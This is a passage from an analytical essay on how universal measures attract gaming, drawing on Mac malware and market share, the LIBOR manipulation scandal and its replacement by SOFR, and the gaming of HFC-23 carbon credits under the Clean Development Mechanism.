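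The Mac's market share is nearly as uncertain. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* put it at roughly 7 per cent worldwide and over 10 per cent in the United States, while Securelist put it at just over 5 per cent worldwide for 2011. TUAW reported a count of visitors to popular websites that found between 11.7 and 17.6 per cent in several rich countries. At the top of that range, O'Donnell's original 80 per cent needs no adjustment.

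O'Donnell made the prediction in advance, with both numbers fixed, and the outbreak came earlier than predicted. Better antivirus software could explain the miss, but so could other things. For example, Apple took 48 days to repair the flaw that led to Flashback after a fix for other systems had come out, so the attackers may have noticed an unusually good opportunity. I think most readers would accept that the model gets the direction right: a small platform becomes more tempting as it grows and as its larger rival improves its defences.

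The model also leaves out competition among attackers. If everyone who attacks a platform has to share what it yields, some attackers should move to the Mac well before the threshold, because they would have it almost to themselves. With antivirus at 80 per cent and a Mac share of 5 per cent, attackers on either platform would earn the same once about a fifth of them worked on Macs, but hardly any did. O'Donnell acknowledges that he ignored the cost of switching targets, which Stefan Savage, a computer scientist interviewed by Scientific American, thought was considerable. Attackers had to learn new skills and buy new software to change platform, while a trade in tools and expertise had grown up around Windows. A measure in wide use for decades may similarly support a trade of coaches and consultants who would lose their investment if they moved to another measure.

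Later figures give the market-share explanation some support, depending on what one counts. In 2015, when the Mac was close to 17 per cent of desktop computers, a security company found 948 samples of Mac malware, compared with 180 in the previous five years combined. MacDailyNews (2015) noted that more than half of it was adware, which forces people to look at advertisements. Most attackers should have switched to the Mac if it had become the better target, but in 2018 the testing company AV-TEST found that Mac malware, which had nearly tripled, was still only 0.15 per cent of all new malware.

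MacRumors (2020) reported an almost opposite result for 2019 from Malwarebytes, an antivirus vendor, which detected 11 threats per Mac and 5.8 per Windows computer. Both results could be correct, because AV-TEST counted new programs and Malwarebytes counted detections on its customers' machines, where one successful piece of adware can appear many thousands of times. Surfshark, another vendor, reported in *Windows users, beware* (2025) that Windows had 71 per cent of the market and 87 per cent of the detections.

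### When platforms, users and attackers all choose

O'Donnell took market shares and defences as given. Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, analyses a game in which they result from people's choices. Two platforms each decide how hard to watch for attacks. Users prefer a popular platform because it lets them work with more people, but they lose that benefit if an attack succeeds. Attackers decide which platform to target. An attacker gains the value at stake if the platform fails to detect the attack and loses the same amount if it does. He pays the cost of the attack either way.

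Arce's summary is that targeting rises with market share whatever a platform's defences. His algebra supports something a little weaker. Let v and w be the values at stake on the two platforms, p and q the chances of detection, and k₁ and k₂ the costs of an attack. It follows from his expression for the attackers' payoffs that a platform becomes a more attractive target as it gains users only if

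(v − 2pv − k₁) + (w − 2qw − k₂) > 0.

Each bracket is the expected profit from an attack on one platform when users have chosen it. The condition holds whenever attacks on both platforms are profitable, so it can fail only if defences are good enough to make attacks on at least one of them lose money. Attackers in the game must choose one of the platforms, so if attacks on both lose money they pick the smaller loss, whereas real attackers would probably attack neither.

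Arce's model leaves the sign of the effect open. He settles it from published studies, none of which he found to contradict the effect. One found that web-server software with a larger market share was at greater risk of compromise, which bears directly on monoculture. Most of the others found that large, rich or well-known organisations suffer more attacks, which is weaker evidence because thieves might prefer a rich company even if it ran software that nobody else used.

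In the same game, better defence can bring a platform more attackers. It makes each attack less profitable, but it also attracts users, which makes the platform a more valuable target. Suppose, with invented figures, that two platforms have half the users each, and that every attack costs 0.1, then earns 1 if it succeeds or loses 1 if it is detected. If both platforms detect 20 per cent of attacks, an attack on either has an expected profit of 0.5. If one platform then raises its detection rate to 25 per cent, the expected profit there falls to 0.4, but attackers will still come to prefer it if its share of users rises above about 56 per cent.

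Users might not respond that strongly. In *Malware and Market Share*, an earlier paper, Arce (2016) modelled security as fixed and found that the ratio of the platforms' market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities, so a platform a quarter as vulnerable as its rival would have twice as many users. The improvement from 20 to 25 per cent would then raise the platform's share only to about 51 per cent, and the better defence would work as intended. The paradox is possible, but only if users care a great deal about a small difference in security.

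Institutions that choose a measure might care that much, since their own decisions look foolish if the measure turns out to be corrupt. A keeper who audits the measure well could persuade one ministry after another to adopt it, and each adoption would give attackers more to gain by corrupting it. Banks around the world came to rely on a single benchmark interest rate, LIBOR, in a roughly similar way.

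### Concentration as a risk in itself

Geer returned to the subject in 2020 with two new co-authors and measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and anything above 2,500 counts as very concentrated. A market split 94 to 6 between two systems scores 8,872. Under the 50 per cent limit that the 2003 report proposed, two systems could still split the market equally, for a score of 5,000. Even four equal systems would score 2,500.

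Geer and colleagues say that concentration affects the threat mainly by redistributing it. While Windows dominated, its users bore attacks that might otherwise have fallen on Mac owners. This is a more modest claim than saying that a monoculture creates additional attackers, and it means that users of small platforms benefit when attackers target the large one.

Concentration can also raise the total risk, because a large target faces more attacks. A big provider that repels 99 per cent of attacks but faces a hundred independent ones has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach, compared with 10 per cent for a small firm that repels only 90 per cent but faces a single attack. But big providers often defend themselves better. For example, an antivirus company with more customers sees new malware sooner, and small financial firms suffer larger direct losses from security failures than big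 ones do. The 2020 paper doesn't establish which effect is usually larger. Its authors chose cases largely because good data existed and acknowledge that the selection wasn't systematic.

One could calculate the same index for measures, using the share of money that depends on each. Fifty equal local measures would score 200. If 30 per cent of the money depended on a capital city's measure and the rest was split equally among the other forty-nine, the score would be 1,000, the same as for ten equal measures. But fifty equal measures would still score 200 if they all shared a weakness, as the postal happiness surveys did in the earlier example.

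### Schneier's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, later decided that its argument had three flaws. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he first notes that two computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, updates, antivirus software and surrounding network. The Storm worm, which he calls particularly virulent, infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1 per cent.

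He next objects that diversity requires more money and expertise. A company that ran half its computers on Windows and half on Linux would need staff who knew both, and he thinks one system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. He also doubts that two systems provide much diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that traditional South American farmers grew. A mixed network may even be less secure, because an attacker can get in through whichever system is weakest.

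In his article, Rosenzweig agrees that most organisations are right to save money by using one system, but thinks that government systems essential to national defence are an exception, because a single failure there could be so damaging. At the time, Microsoft had about 85 per cent of the American government's market for office software. He wants agencies to buy communications software from at least two suppliers and accepts that this will be less efficient. He discloses that his consulting firm has had clients with an interest in such decisions.

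He doesn't address the weakest-system problem, which simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose any system has a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year. An organisation with one system has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If it divides its computers equally between two systems with independent flaws, it has a 19 per cent chance of losing at least half of them, but only a 1 per cent chance of losing them all. The expected loss is the same. Diversity is worth paying for if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half, which is plausible for an army's communications and less so for a firm that can send its staff home for a day. It is a poor choice if a thief who gets into either half can steal everything.

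### From software to wellbeing

The Mac's long period of safety is a reason for care in judging local measures. Mac owners took the absence of attacks as proof of good design, but attackers had mostly not tried. Arce advises scepticism about small platforms that claim to be very secure, and the same applies to a town's happiness survey that nobody has ever been caught gaming.

Schneier's point about differences between installations applies less well to a universal measure of wellbeing. Nobody minds if two Windows computers have different settings, and the differences stop some attacks. But the measure gives comparable scores only if every place applies it the same way, so a good keeper will try to remove such differences. This would make the measure closer to the 1970 corn crop than Windows ever was. His point about cost applies almost unchanged, since fifty local measures need statisticians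 and auditors in fifty places.

People whose computers have malware generally want to get rid of it, so they will report it and install a repair. But a city with an inflated wellbeing score may have inflated it deliberately. If so, it has no reason to tell the keeper and would want to oppose a correction.

Repairs to software can also work quickly. The security company Symantec's count of Flashback infections fell from more than 600,000 to about 140,000 within a couple of weeks (Burt, 2012, *Macs, iPhones, iPads Are Now Bigger Targets for Malware, Attackers*). Not every repair goes so well. A fix for the flaw behind Slammer had been available for six months when the worm struck. About 17 per cent of Mac users in 2012 had systems too old for Apple's security updates, though nobody disagreed about what a repaired Mac should do.

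The keeper of a measure can repair some faults quickly. If landlords are filling in their tenants' happiness surveys, the keeper can check identities in the next round without changing what the survey measures. A fault in the definition of wellbeing is much harder to fix. Suppose an index rewards time spent with other people, and cities have learned to raise their scores by making benefit claimants attend social clubs. The keeper could count only company that people enjoy, but this would change whose lives the index treats as going well and break the comparison with earlier years. Cities that had done well honestly under the old definition would lose money and object. They might also suspect the keeper of changing the definition to favour somebody else, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. The argument could last for years, and until it ended cities could keep using the clubs to raise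 their scores.

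## LIBOR, one interest rate behind trillions in contracts

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks would have to pay to borrow from one another without collateral. Unlike the happiness indexes, it had enormous sums depending on it, and investigators found written requests to raise or lower it. Duffie and Stein (2015), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, trace the rate to 1969, when a group of London banks introduced it to attract foreign borrowers such as the Shah of Iran. By 1984 the British Bankers' Association had made it an official benchmark, so a trade body that represented banks was in charge of it.

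### How banks set the rate

Each working day the association asked a panel of banks what rate they could borrow at from other banks just before 11 a.m. It discarded the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest. The dollar panel had 16 banks in 2005, according to Money and Banking's 2017 article *Eclipsing LIBOR*. The association did the same for ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths, from overnight to twelve months, so it published 150 rates a day. This was not really metric pluralism, because one association produced all 150 rates by the same method, and a trick that worked on one would probably work on the others. Most of the money also depended on only a few of the rates, above all the three-month dollar rate.

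Discarding the extreme answers limited how far one dishonest bank could move the rate, but it could still move it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the association averages eight answers after discarding the rest, and a bank whose honest answer of 5 per cent would have been counted says 6 per cent instead. The association discards the 6 per cent, but keeps another bank's answer of 5.04 per cent that it would otherwise have discarded as too high. The average rises by 0.04/8, or 0.005 percentage points, which is half a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Some banks acted together, which could move the rate further.

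Banks had two motives for giving false answers. One was to appear healthy during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The association published each answer under the bank's name, so a bank that admitted to high borrowing costs would have looked close to failure, and some banks understated theirs. Their answers were so similar that journalists became suspicious in 2008, and researchers later found that LIBOR had been persistently too low.

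This motive has little to do with how many contracts used LIBOR. A frightened bank would have understated its borrowing costs in any survey its lenders were likely to read. But widespread adoption may have made the understatement harder to correct. In a 2020 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Benchmark Competition Would Benefit Financial Markets*, the legal scholar Sue Guan writes that regulators at the Bank of England seem to have implicitly endorsed manipulation in 2008 because they feared a loss of confidence in the banks. If she is right, LIBOR had become so important that officials preferred a false rate to an accurate one.

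The other motive was profit on trades, and this one does grow with adoption. In an interest-rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate of interest on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that moves with LIBOR. They never exchange the sum itself, which is called the notional amount. Suppose a trader will receive three-month LIBOR on a notional amount of 10 billion dollars. If LIBOR is one basis point higher on the day that fixes the payment, the trader receives an extra

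10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 1/4 = 250,000 dollars.

A trader at a panel bank could ask for that basis point by writing to the colleague who submitted the bank's answer. Apart from the risk of punishment, the attack took only the effort of writing an email. American investigators published such messages from Barclays. In one, which begins "Your annoying colleague again", the writer wanted a high one-month rate and, if possible, a low three-month rate.

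Every swap has a winner and a loser, so for each trader who wanted LIBOR higher, somebody else would gain if it fell. Rival attackers could therefore partly cancel each other out, which won't happen with a school test if every school wants a higher score. Over several years, traders' requests may have biased LIBOR less than the banks' fear of looking weak did. But someone with a large swap could still lose money if a request moved the rate on a single day.

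### How adoption raised the stake

Duffie and Stein explain the manipulation as a side effect of LIBOR's usefulness. Before LIBOR, each American bank quoted loans at a margin above its own "prime rate", so borrowers had to shop around to judge an offer. With a shared rate, a borrower could see at once that LIBOR plus 2 per cent was cheaper than LIBOR plus 2.5. The two parties to a contract also couldn't dispute the rate later, because a third party had published it.

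These savings led more people to base contracts on LIBOR, and that attracted still more, because in a busy market it is easier to find somebody to trade with and dealers charge less for each trade. Many people who used LIBOR contracts only wanted to insure against changes in the general level of interest rates, or to bet on them. They didn't need the part of LIBOR that rose when banks seemed riskier to lend to, but they accepted it because LIBOR contracts were so cheap to trade. Exchanges and dealers then created futures and options that depended on LIBOR, which made LIBOR even more attractive to use.

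The same concentration made manipulation more profitable. More money changed hands for each basis point, and a trader could quickly build up a very large position in such a busy market. In the threshold model described earlier, the share of the stake that an attacker can capture is fixed, but a LIBOR trader could increase that share by buying more swaps before asking for a favour.

Duffie and Stein take their figures for dollar contracts from a 2014 report by one of the two official groups they helped lead.

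| Type of dollar contract | Total, in trillions of dollars | Share linked to LIBOR |
|---|---|---|
| Large loans shared among several lenders | 3.4 | 97% |
| Other business and commercial property loans | 6.5 | 30–50% |
| Home mortgages | 9.6 | 15% |
| Interest-rate swaps | 107 | 65% |
| Other derivatives traded off exchanges | 64 | 65% |
| Options and futures traded on exchanges | 33 | 82–98% |

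The LIBOR-linked derivatives in the last three rows add up to about 140 trillion dollars. According to Money and Banking, that was more than twelve times the LIBOR-linked debt. Estimates for all currencies together are 350 trillion dollars in that article and 400 trillion in the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024).

These are notional amounts, so they greatly exaggerate what anyone could have stolen. But if LIBOR had been one basis point too high for a year on 350 trillion dollars of contracts, about 35 billion dollars would have gone to the wrong people. Guan cites an estimate that a change of 25 basis points could bring Citigroup 936 million dollars of interest in one quarter, and JPMorgan 337 million.

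### Why nobody would leave alone

People kept using LIBOR even after they knew that traders were manipulating it. Duffie and Stein think the reason was a coordination problem. Many users might have preferred everyone to move to a safer rate, but none wanted to go first.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has a swap on 1 billion dollars. Few dealers offer swaps on a little-used rate, so using one would cost the company an extra half a basis point, or 50,000 dollars, a year. If it stays with LIBOR, manipulation will hurt it on some days and help it on others, and the gains and losses may nearly cancel out over a year. The company would pay the whole 50,000 dollars for leaving, while the manipulators would hardly notice the loss of 1 billion dollars from their 140 trillion.

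Later trading data fit this account. In 2017 the head of Britain's financial regulator called for markets to move off LIBOR before 2022. The official replacement in the dollar market was SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate. Clarus' *RFR Adoption Review 2023* reports that less than 6 per cent of the interest-rate risk traded in dollars used SOFR in June 2021, and only 25 per cent in November. American regulators had told banks to stop writing new LIBOR contracts by the end of December. The Swiss market also waited, and finished its move only when the clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of most swaps, converted the remaining contracts.

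### More transactions behind the rate

The first remedy Duffie and Stein discuss is to calculate LIBOR from loans that banks have taken out, instead of from the banks' opinions. But on most days, most banks didn't borrow from one another for three months, so the official groups proposed also counting what banks borrowed from other large investors. A trial used data from a unit of J.P. Morgan, and the data covered a little under half of this wider market. They included only 25 to 30 three-month loans on a typical day, worth about $1 billion in total, and between three and eight on the quietest days.

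About 100 trillion dollars of swaps depended on that rate, or 100,000 times a day's borrowing. Duffie and Stein acknowledge that this compares a day's activity with contracts built up over years. Comparing a day's trading in LIBOR derivatives with a day's borrowing gives a ratio of about 1,000. They think a market so small can't safely support so many contracts, because someone could take out real loans at artificial rates.

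Some simple algebra shows when this would pay. Suppose the keeper averages the rates on one day's loans, and gives each loan a weight in proportion to its size. Honest borrowers take out loans worth M. An attacker borrows an extra amount x and deliberately pays a rate δ higher than everybody else, which costs xδ a year. The average rises by δx/(M + x). If the attacker also holds contracts that pay LIBOR on a sum P for the same period, the contracts earn an extra Pδx/(M + x) a year. This is more than the cost if

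P > M + x.

The attack is therefore profitable if the attacker's position is larger than all of that day's borrowing, including the attacker's own. If honest borrowing were 1 billion dollars, the trader with a 10 billion dollar position could borrow 250 million at a rate ten basis points too high. Overpaying for three months would cost 62,500 dollars, but the average would rise by two basis points and the swap would earn an extra 500,000 dollars.

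Banks made this worse by turning to loans backed by collateral after 2003. By 2015, short-term lending without collateral in the euro area had fallen by about 85 per cent. The value of contracts tied to LIBOR had grown for decades, but the market that was supposed to support the rate was shrinking.

### Two rates, or many

The other remedy is to use different rates for different purposes. Duffie and Stein want to keep an improved LIBOR for bank loans, because a bank that lends at LIBOR has some protection if all banks' borrowing costs go up. Most derivatives would use a second rate, based on a much larger market and with almost no default risk.

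Under this plan, most of the money would depend on the rate that was harder to move, instead of being divided equally as it was among the fifty local measures in the first section's example. The weaker rate would keep the loans and bonds that needed it, which made up less than a tenth of the total. A trader could still manipulate it, but would find it harder to build an enormous position in such a small derivatives market.

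Guan goes further and wants several benchmarks to compete for the same uses. A manipulator would gain less from each, and if one proved corrupt, its users could switch to another more easily than they could abandon LIBOR. She compares this to the American stock market, where an investor who no longer trusted the Dow Jones index could follow the S&P 500. She also thinks that a benchmark administrator without competitors has too little reason to watch for wrongdoing or improve its methods.

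Under this proposal, the benchmarks might not stay equal for long. Duffie and Stein (2014), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial-Market Benchmarks*, an earlier draft of their paper, expect that traders may drift to the most transparent benchmark when there are several. The savings that made LIBOR dominant would then make one of its competitors dominant. Regulators might have to intervene permanently to prevent this, perhaps by making banks set aside more capital against contracts on the largest benchmark. Users would bear the cost of thinner markets.

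Competition could also weaken the keepers' standards if they want to please whoever chooses the benchmark, as rating agencies may. The risk is probably smaller for a swap between two large banks, because one gains when the rate rises and the other gains when it falls. But a household taking out a mortgage can't bargain over which benchmark its bank uses.

Competition alone would probably not have stopped LIBOR traders either. If ten rates had shared the dollar contracts equally, and our trader had held 1 billion dollars on each, one basis point on any of them would have been worth 25,000 dollars, which is still enough to make sending an email worthwhile. Because manipulation took so little effort, only a very large number of benchmarks would have made it unprofitable, unless the risk of punishment was also high.

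### The end of LIBOR

Barclays settled with American and European regulators in 2012, and about a dozen financial firms eventually paid more than 9 billion dollars in fines. A new company, ICE Benchmark Administration, took over LIBOR from the bankers' association in 2014. It dropped half the currencies and more than half the loan lengths, wrote a code of conduct, and delayed publishing the rate each bank submitted, which gave weak banks less reason to pretend to be strong.

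But three years later only a little over a third of the answers for three-month dollar LIBOR came from actual transactions. Banks no longer wanted to supply opinions that might get them sued, and regulators had to persuade them to stay on the panel. The Alternative Reference Rates Committee, a group of American firms that the Federal Reserve had convened to find a replacement, wrote in its closing report that better governance could not make up for too few loans (ARRC 2023).

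In June 2017 the committee chose the rate that became SOFR. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from overnight loans backed by American government debt. Lenders make about 1 trillion dollars of these loans on an average day, according to the LSTA, a trade body for the loan market. By the condition above, an attacker would need a position of more than 1 trillion dollars to profit, a hundred times the position in our example. SOFR is also a median, the middle rate when the loans are ranked by rate, so overpaying by fifty basis points moves it no more than overpaying just enough to exceed the median.

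The dollar LIBOR panel submitted its last answers on 30 June 2023. A temporary version of the rate, kept for old contracts, ended on 30 September 2024. The New York Fed reports that the American transition took billions of dollars, millions of hours of work and an act of Congress.

### The traders' convictions

Britain's Serious Fraud Office also prosecuted individuals. Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, received a 14-year sentence in 2015, later cut to 11 on appeal. Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, received four years in 2019 over Euribor, a similar rate for the euro. The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025 in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*.

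At Hayes's trial, the judge told the jury that an answer influenced by a trading advantage could not, as a matter of law, be honest. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a bank often had a range of rates at which it might be able to borrow, and choosing among them was a matter of opinion. An answer was false only if the person who submitted it didn't believe it, and the jury should have decided whether that was so. Hayes admitted asking for rates within the range that suited him, but denied asking anyone to submit a rate they didn't believe. The court added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him.

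The prosecutors decided against a retrial. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025, since updated) records that the Court of Appeal overturned five more convictions on 7 October 2026. Two days later the court overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty. According to Arab News' *London court quashes rate-rigging conviction of ex-Deutsche Bank trader Bittar*, the office had prosecuted 20 people in total, of whom 11 were acquitted and nine convicted. One of the nine convictions remains.

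These rulings affect the expected penalty, and so the attack cost. Duffie and Stein had concluded that some manipulation might be unavoidable in any very large derivatives market, and wanted strict law enforcement for whatever better design couldn't prevent. But it is hard to prove that an opinion is insincere, as it is with answers to a happiness survey.

A measure based on opinions can also move without anybody lying. Suppose each of the eight banks in the average could honestly submit any rate within two basis points of its best guess. If all eight chose the top of their range, LIBOR would be two basis points higher, and our trader would gain 500,000 dollars.

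### Where the stake went

The reform mostly made the benchmark harder to attack and did much less to spread contracts across several benchmarks. The New York Fed calls SOFR the dominant dollar benchmark. In 2022 it already accounted for more than 90 per cent of the daily risk traded in ordinary interest-rate swaps, according to a speech by the chairman of the American derivatives regulator, quoted by Treliant. Dollar traders moved from one universal measure to another, as we would expect from the coordination problem. Every SOFR contract now also depends on the New York Fed calculating the rate correctly, and the size of the loan market offers no protection against a mistake in that calculation.

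Some division did take place, as contracts in sterling and Swiss francs moved to separate rates called SONIA and SARON. Each currency had its own LIBOR before, so this didn't reduce the value of contracts tied to the dollar rate, but a way of manipulating one of the new rates is less likely to work on the others. Regulators also allow a second dollar rate, Term SOFR, which lets borrowers know at the start of a period what the interest will be. The committee's guidance specifically allows its use in business loans (LSTA, 2023). An international review found it less robust than SOFR and said that its use should remain limited, particularly in derivatives. This arrangement is close to what Duffie and Stein wanted, except that Term SOFR contains no allowance for the risk that banks will fail.

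A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Warn Against Use of Credit Sensitive Rates* (2024) reports that, on the day after LIBOR ended, British authorities warned firms against replacing it with rates that include bank credit risk. Such rates have to draw on banks' borrowing without collateral, the market that had been too small to support LIBOR.

SOFR looks much harder to manipulate than LIBOR, though it is too early to say that nobody can do it. Part of the improvement came from measuring a nearly riskless rate instead of what banks pay to borrow from each other. During the financial crisis, LIBOR rose by several percentage points while the rates on American government debt fell. A bank whose loans followed a nearly riskless rate would have earned less while paying more to borrow. Guan considers this a serious loss for lenders. The keeper of a wellbeing index could make a similar trade by replacing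 people's reported satisfaction with death records, which are harder to fake but leave out nearly everything that makes one long life better than another.

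## Carbon credits and the gas HFC-23

LIBOR attracted attackers because so many contracts depended on it. A universal measure can also invite gaming because every unit of score earns the same payment, however cheaply it was produced. Buyers who want the most units for their money will look for the cheapest source in the world. This is usually an advantage, and perhaps the best reason to have a common unit. But sometimes the cheapest way to score is to create a harm and then charge for removing it, as people supposedly did when they bred cobras to collect the bounty on them.

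### One unit for every greenhouse gas

Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they trap heat and how long they stay in the air. To add them together, governments convert each one into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap as much heat over a century. In the carbon markets that grew out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

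The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let projects in developing countries earn one tradable credit for each tonne of emissions they cut. A European company could buy the credit and emit an extra tonne. Scientific American's *Making Carbon Markets Work* gives the example of a British firm that pays for a wind farm in China. The baseline is the emissions from the coal that the Chinese would otherwise have burned. The firm's credits equal the baseline minus the wind farm's own emissions, which are close to zero. Inspectors can check a project's emissions but not its baseline, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. The CDM's Executive Board, which was responsible for this measure, therefore approved a rule for estimating the baseline of each type of project.

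HFC-23 is a waste gas from factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for some plastics. For every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, a factory produces about 1.4 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23, depending on how it runs the process. An incinerator can destroy nearly all of the HFC-23. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, knew of no factory in a developing country that had installed an incinerator without the credits.

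### What the waste gas was worth

At a waste ratio of 3 per cent, a factory that makes a tonne of refrigerant also makes 30 kilograms of HFC-23. If it burns the gas, it earns

0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits.

These credits bring in 3,510 dollars at 10 dollars each, well below the 2008 peak of over 24 euros reported in Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all*. Running the incinerator costs about 8 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 28 dollars here, according to *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a submission to the UN by the campaign group CDM Watch. In 2008 the refrigerant sold in China for as little as 8,000 yuan a tonne, then roughly 1,200 dollars. The Chinese government took 65 per cent of the credit revenue in tax, which left 1,228 dollars, about as much as a tonne of the refrigerant would fetch at that price.

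Incinerators were also cheap to build. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* describes a plan for one in the Chinese city of Quzhou that would cost 5 million dollars and earn about 500 million dollars in credits. The factory's owners, a Chinese government fund, and a group of consultants and bankers in London would share the profit. Munnings and colleagues use a higher cost of 13.6 million dollars per incinerator, or about 260 million dollars for all 19 HFC-23 projects. By July 2015 these projects had received 540 million credits. The UNFCCC's *Approaches for AM0001*, a 2011 note by the UN panel that advised the Board, gives a market price of about 7 dollars per credit. Even at that price, the credits would have been worth nearly 3.8 billion dollars.

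The legal scholar Michael Wara drew attention to this gap early, in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007). Eaton (2007) reported in *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* that Wara had found that a small number of Chinese and Indian factories supplied the largest volume of cuts on the market, and that buyers were wasting billions of dollars. Carbon Market Watch later calculated, in *Double standards on offsets in EU legislation* (2013), that Europe had spent 1.8 billion euros on HFC-23 credits from 2008 to 2010, while destroying the gas had cost 25.6 million euros. Europe therefore paid about 70 times the cost of destruction.

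The common unit made this gap possible. European companies bought credits because cutting their own emissions cost more, so the price of a credit depended partly on the cost of cutting carbon dioxide in Europe. If governments had instead set up a separate market for HFC-23, competition among factories would probably have pushed the price of those credits down towards a few cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

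Let p be the credit price, d the cost of destroying a tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and g the number of tonnes that a tonne of the gas counts for. A factory gains by making an extra tonne of waste gas if doing so costs less than

g(p − d).

With the figures above, this is 11,700 × 9.92, or about 116,000 dollars. A factory with a waste ratio of 3 per cent makes 33 tonnes of refrigerant for each tonne of waste gas. It could therefore profit even if it threw the refrigerant away, as long as making it cost less than about 3,500 dollars a tonne. The refrigerant is also a greenhouse gas. A factory that made a tonne and vented it would earn 351 credits while emitting the equivalent of 1,810 tonnes of carbon dioxide. CDM Watch pointed out this possibility but did not identify any factory that had done it.

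A fund that paid a fixed price for each extra point of reported wellbeing would run a similar risk. An employer might profit by making the night shift miserable for a year and then collecting payment for improving it.

### How factories responded to the caps

Outsiders foresaw the problem before most of the money arrived. Perspectives (2004), a consultancy, warned that a generous baseline could encourage "sloppy operation" of the factories. Schneider (2004) and his colleagues at the Öko-Institut, a German research body, calculated that credits would greatly affect the cost of making the refrigerant.

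The Board later capped both parts of the baseline. A factory could earn credits on no more refrigerant than its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. The waste ratio it could claim was 3 per cent or its own lowest annual ratio from those years, whichever was lower. New factories could not take part. A factory gained nothing by raising its waste ratio above the limit, but lost credits if the ratio fell below it. It therefore had a reason not to lower the ratio, although doing so would save raw material. It also had a reason to make refrigerant up to its production limit, regardless of demand.

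CDM Watch examined 163 monitoring reports from factories that had received credits by February 2010. In the years before the scheme, annual waste ratios had ranged from 1.64 to 5.44 per cent. Once the factories could earn credits, most had ratios at or just above their limits. One factory's ratio started below its limit and was above it in every later report, perhaps because its managers had worked out how the rule awarded credits.

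The best evidence comes from two factories that reached their production limits early and so could not earn credits for one whole reporting period. Both ran at much lower waste ratios then. One of them, at Changshu in China, averaged 1.1 per cent over five months while making a normal amount of refrigerant, according to the UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001*, another paper by the UN panel. Under the rule, its limit should have been 1.64 per cent, its lowest ratio in the baseline years. If it would have run at 1.1 per cent without the scheme, about a third of its credits were for gas it need not have made. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also found that factories produced significantly less waste gas when they could not claim credits.

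Factories also timed production around their annual limits. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, then cut back or shut down, and increased production again on the first day of the next crediting year. The UN panel counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached their limits.

In November 2010 the panel concluded, in the UNFCCC's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues*, that CDM Watch was right about the particular factories but that not all factories behaved this way. A factory might stop at its limit because its managers had scheduled annual maintenance for then. The waste ratio also depends on the age of the catalyst and how hard the factory is working, so a drop at one factory might be a coincidence, though drops at both are harder to explain that way. The panel also noticed that the rule didn't prevent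 measure shopping, in which a factory measures its waste gas several times and reports the figure it likes best. Some reported ratios may therefore have stayed near the limit without any change in how the factory ran.

### The Russian projects

Russian factories went further and increased their gas production under Joint Implementation, a scheme similar to the CDM for countries with their own emission limits. In 2015 Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published a study of three Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, an even more potent gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, the projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that output of the factories' main products did not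 rise to match, so customer demand can't explain the extra gas. The Chinese factories had been slow to reduce their waste, but the caps gave them no reason to generate more than the limit.

The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Kollmuss as saying the researchers could not prove fraud, only show that production rose as soon as it could earn credits. It also reports that Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, rejected the findings.

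Joint Implementation used the same unit as the CDM, but host governments could approve projects themselves without international oversight. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimate that about three-quarters of its credits probably did not represent additional cuts. These credits may have allowed an extra 600 million tonnes of global emissions. Dividing the keeper's work between countries gave little protection while the unit stayed universal, because a false credit could still be sold to foreign buyers, and the government responsible for checking it might want its own factories to get the money.

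### Whether the climate lost

Munnings and colleagues accept that factories gamed the CDM, but point out that the baselines also gave some factories too few credits. Demand for the refrigerant was growing quickly while each factory's limits stayed fixed, so a factory that would have expanded anyway destroyed some gas without receiving credits for it.

They compared the two errors for 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. In their middle scenario, factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not otherwise have emitted and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit, so the errors almost exactly cancel. Their other scenarios that allow for gaming range from a net increase of 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a net cut of 503 million.

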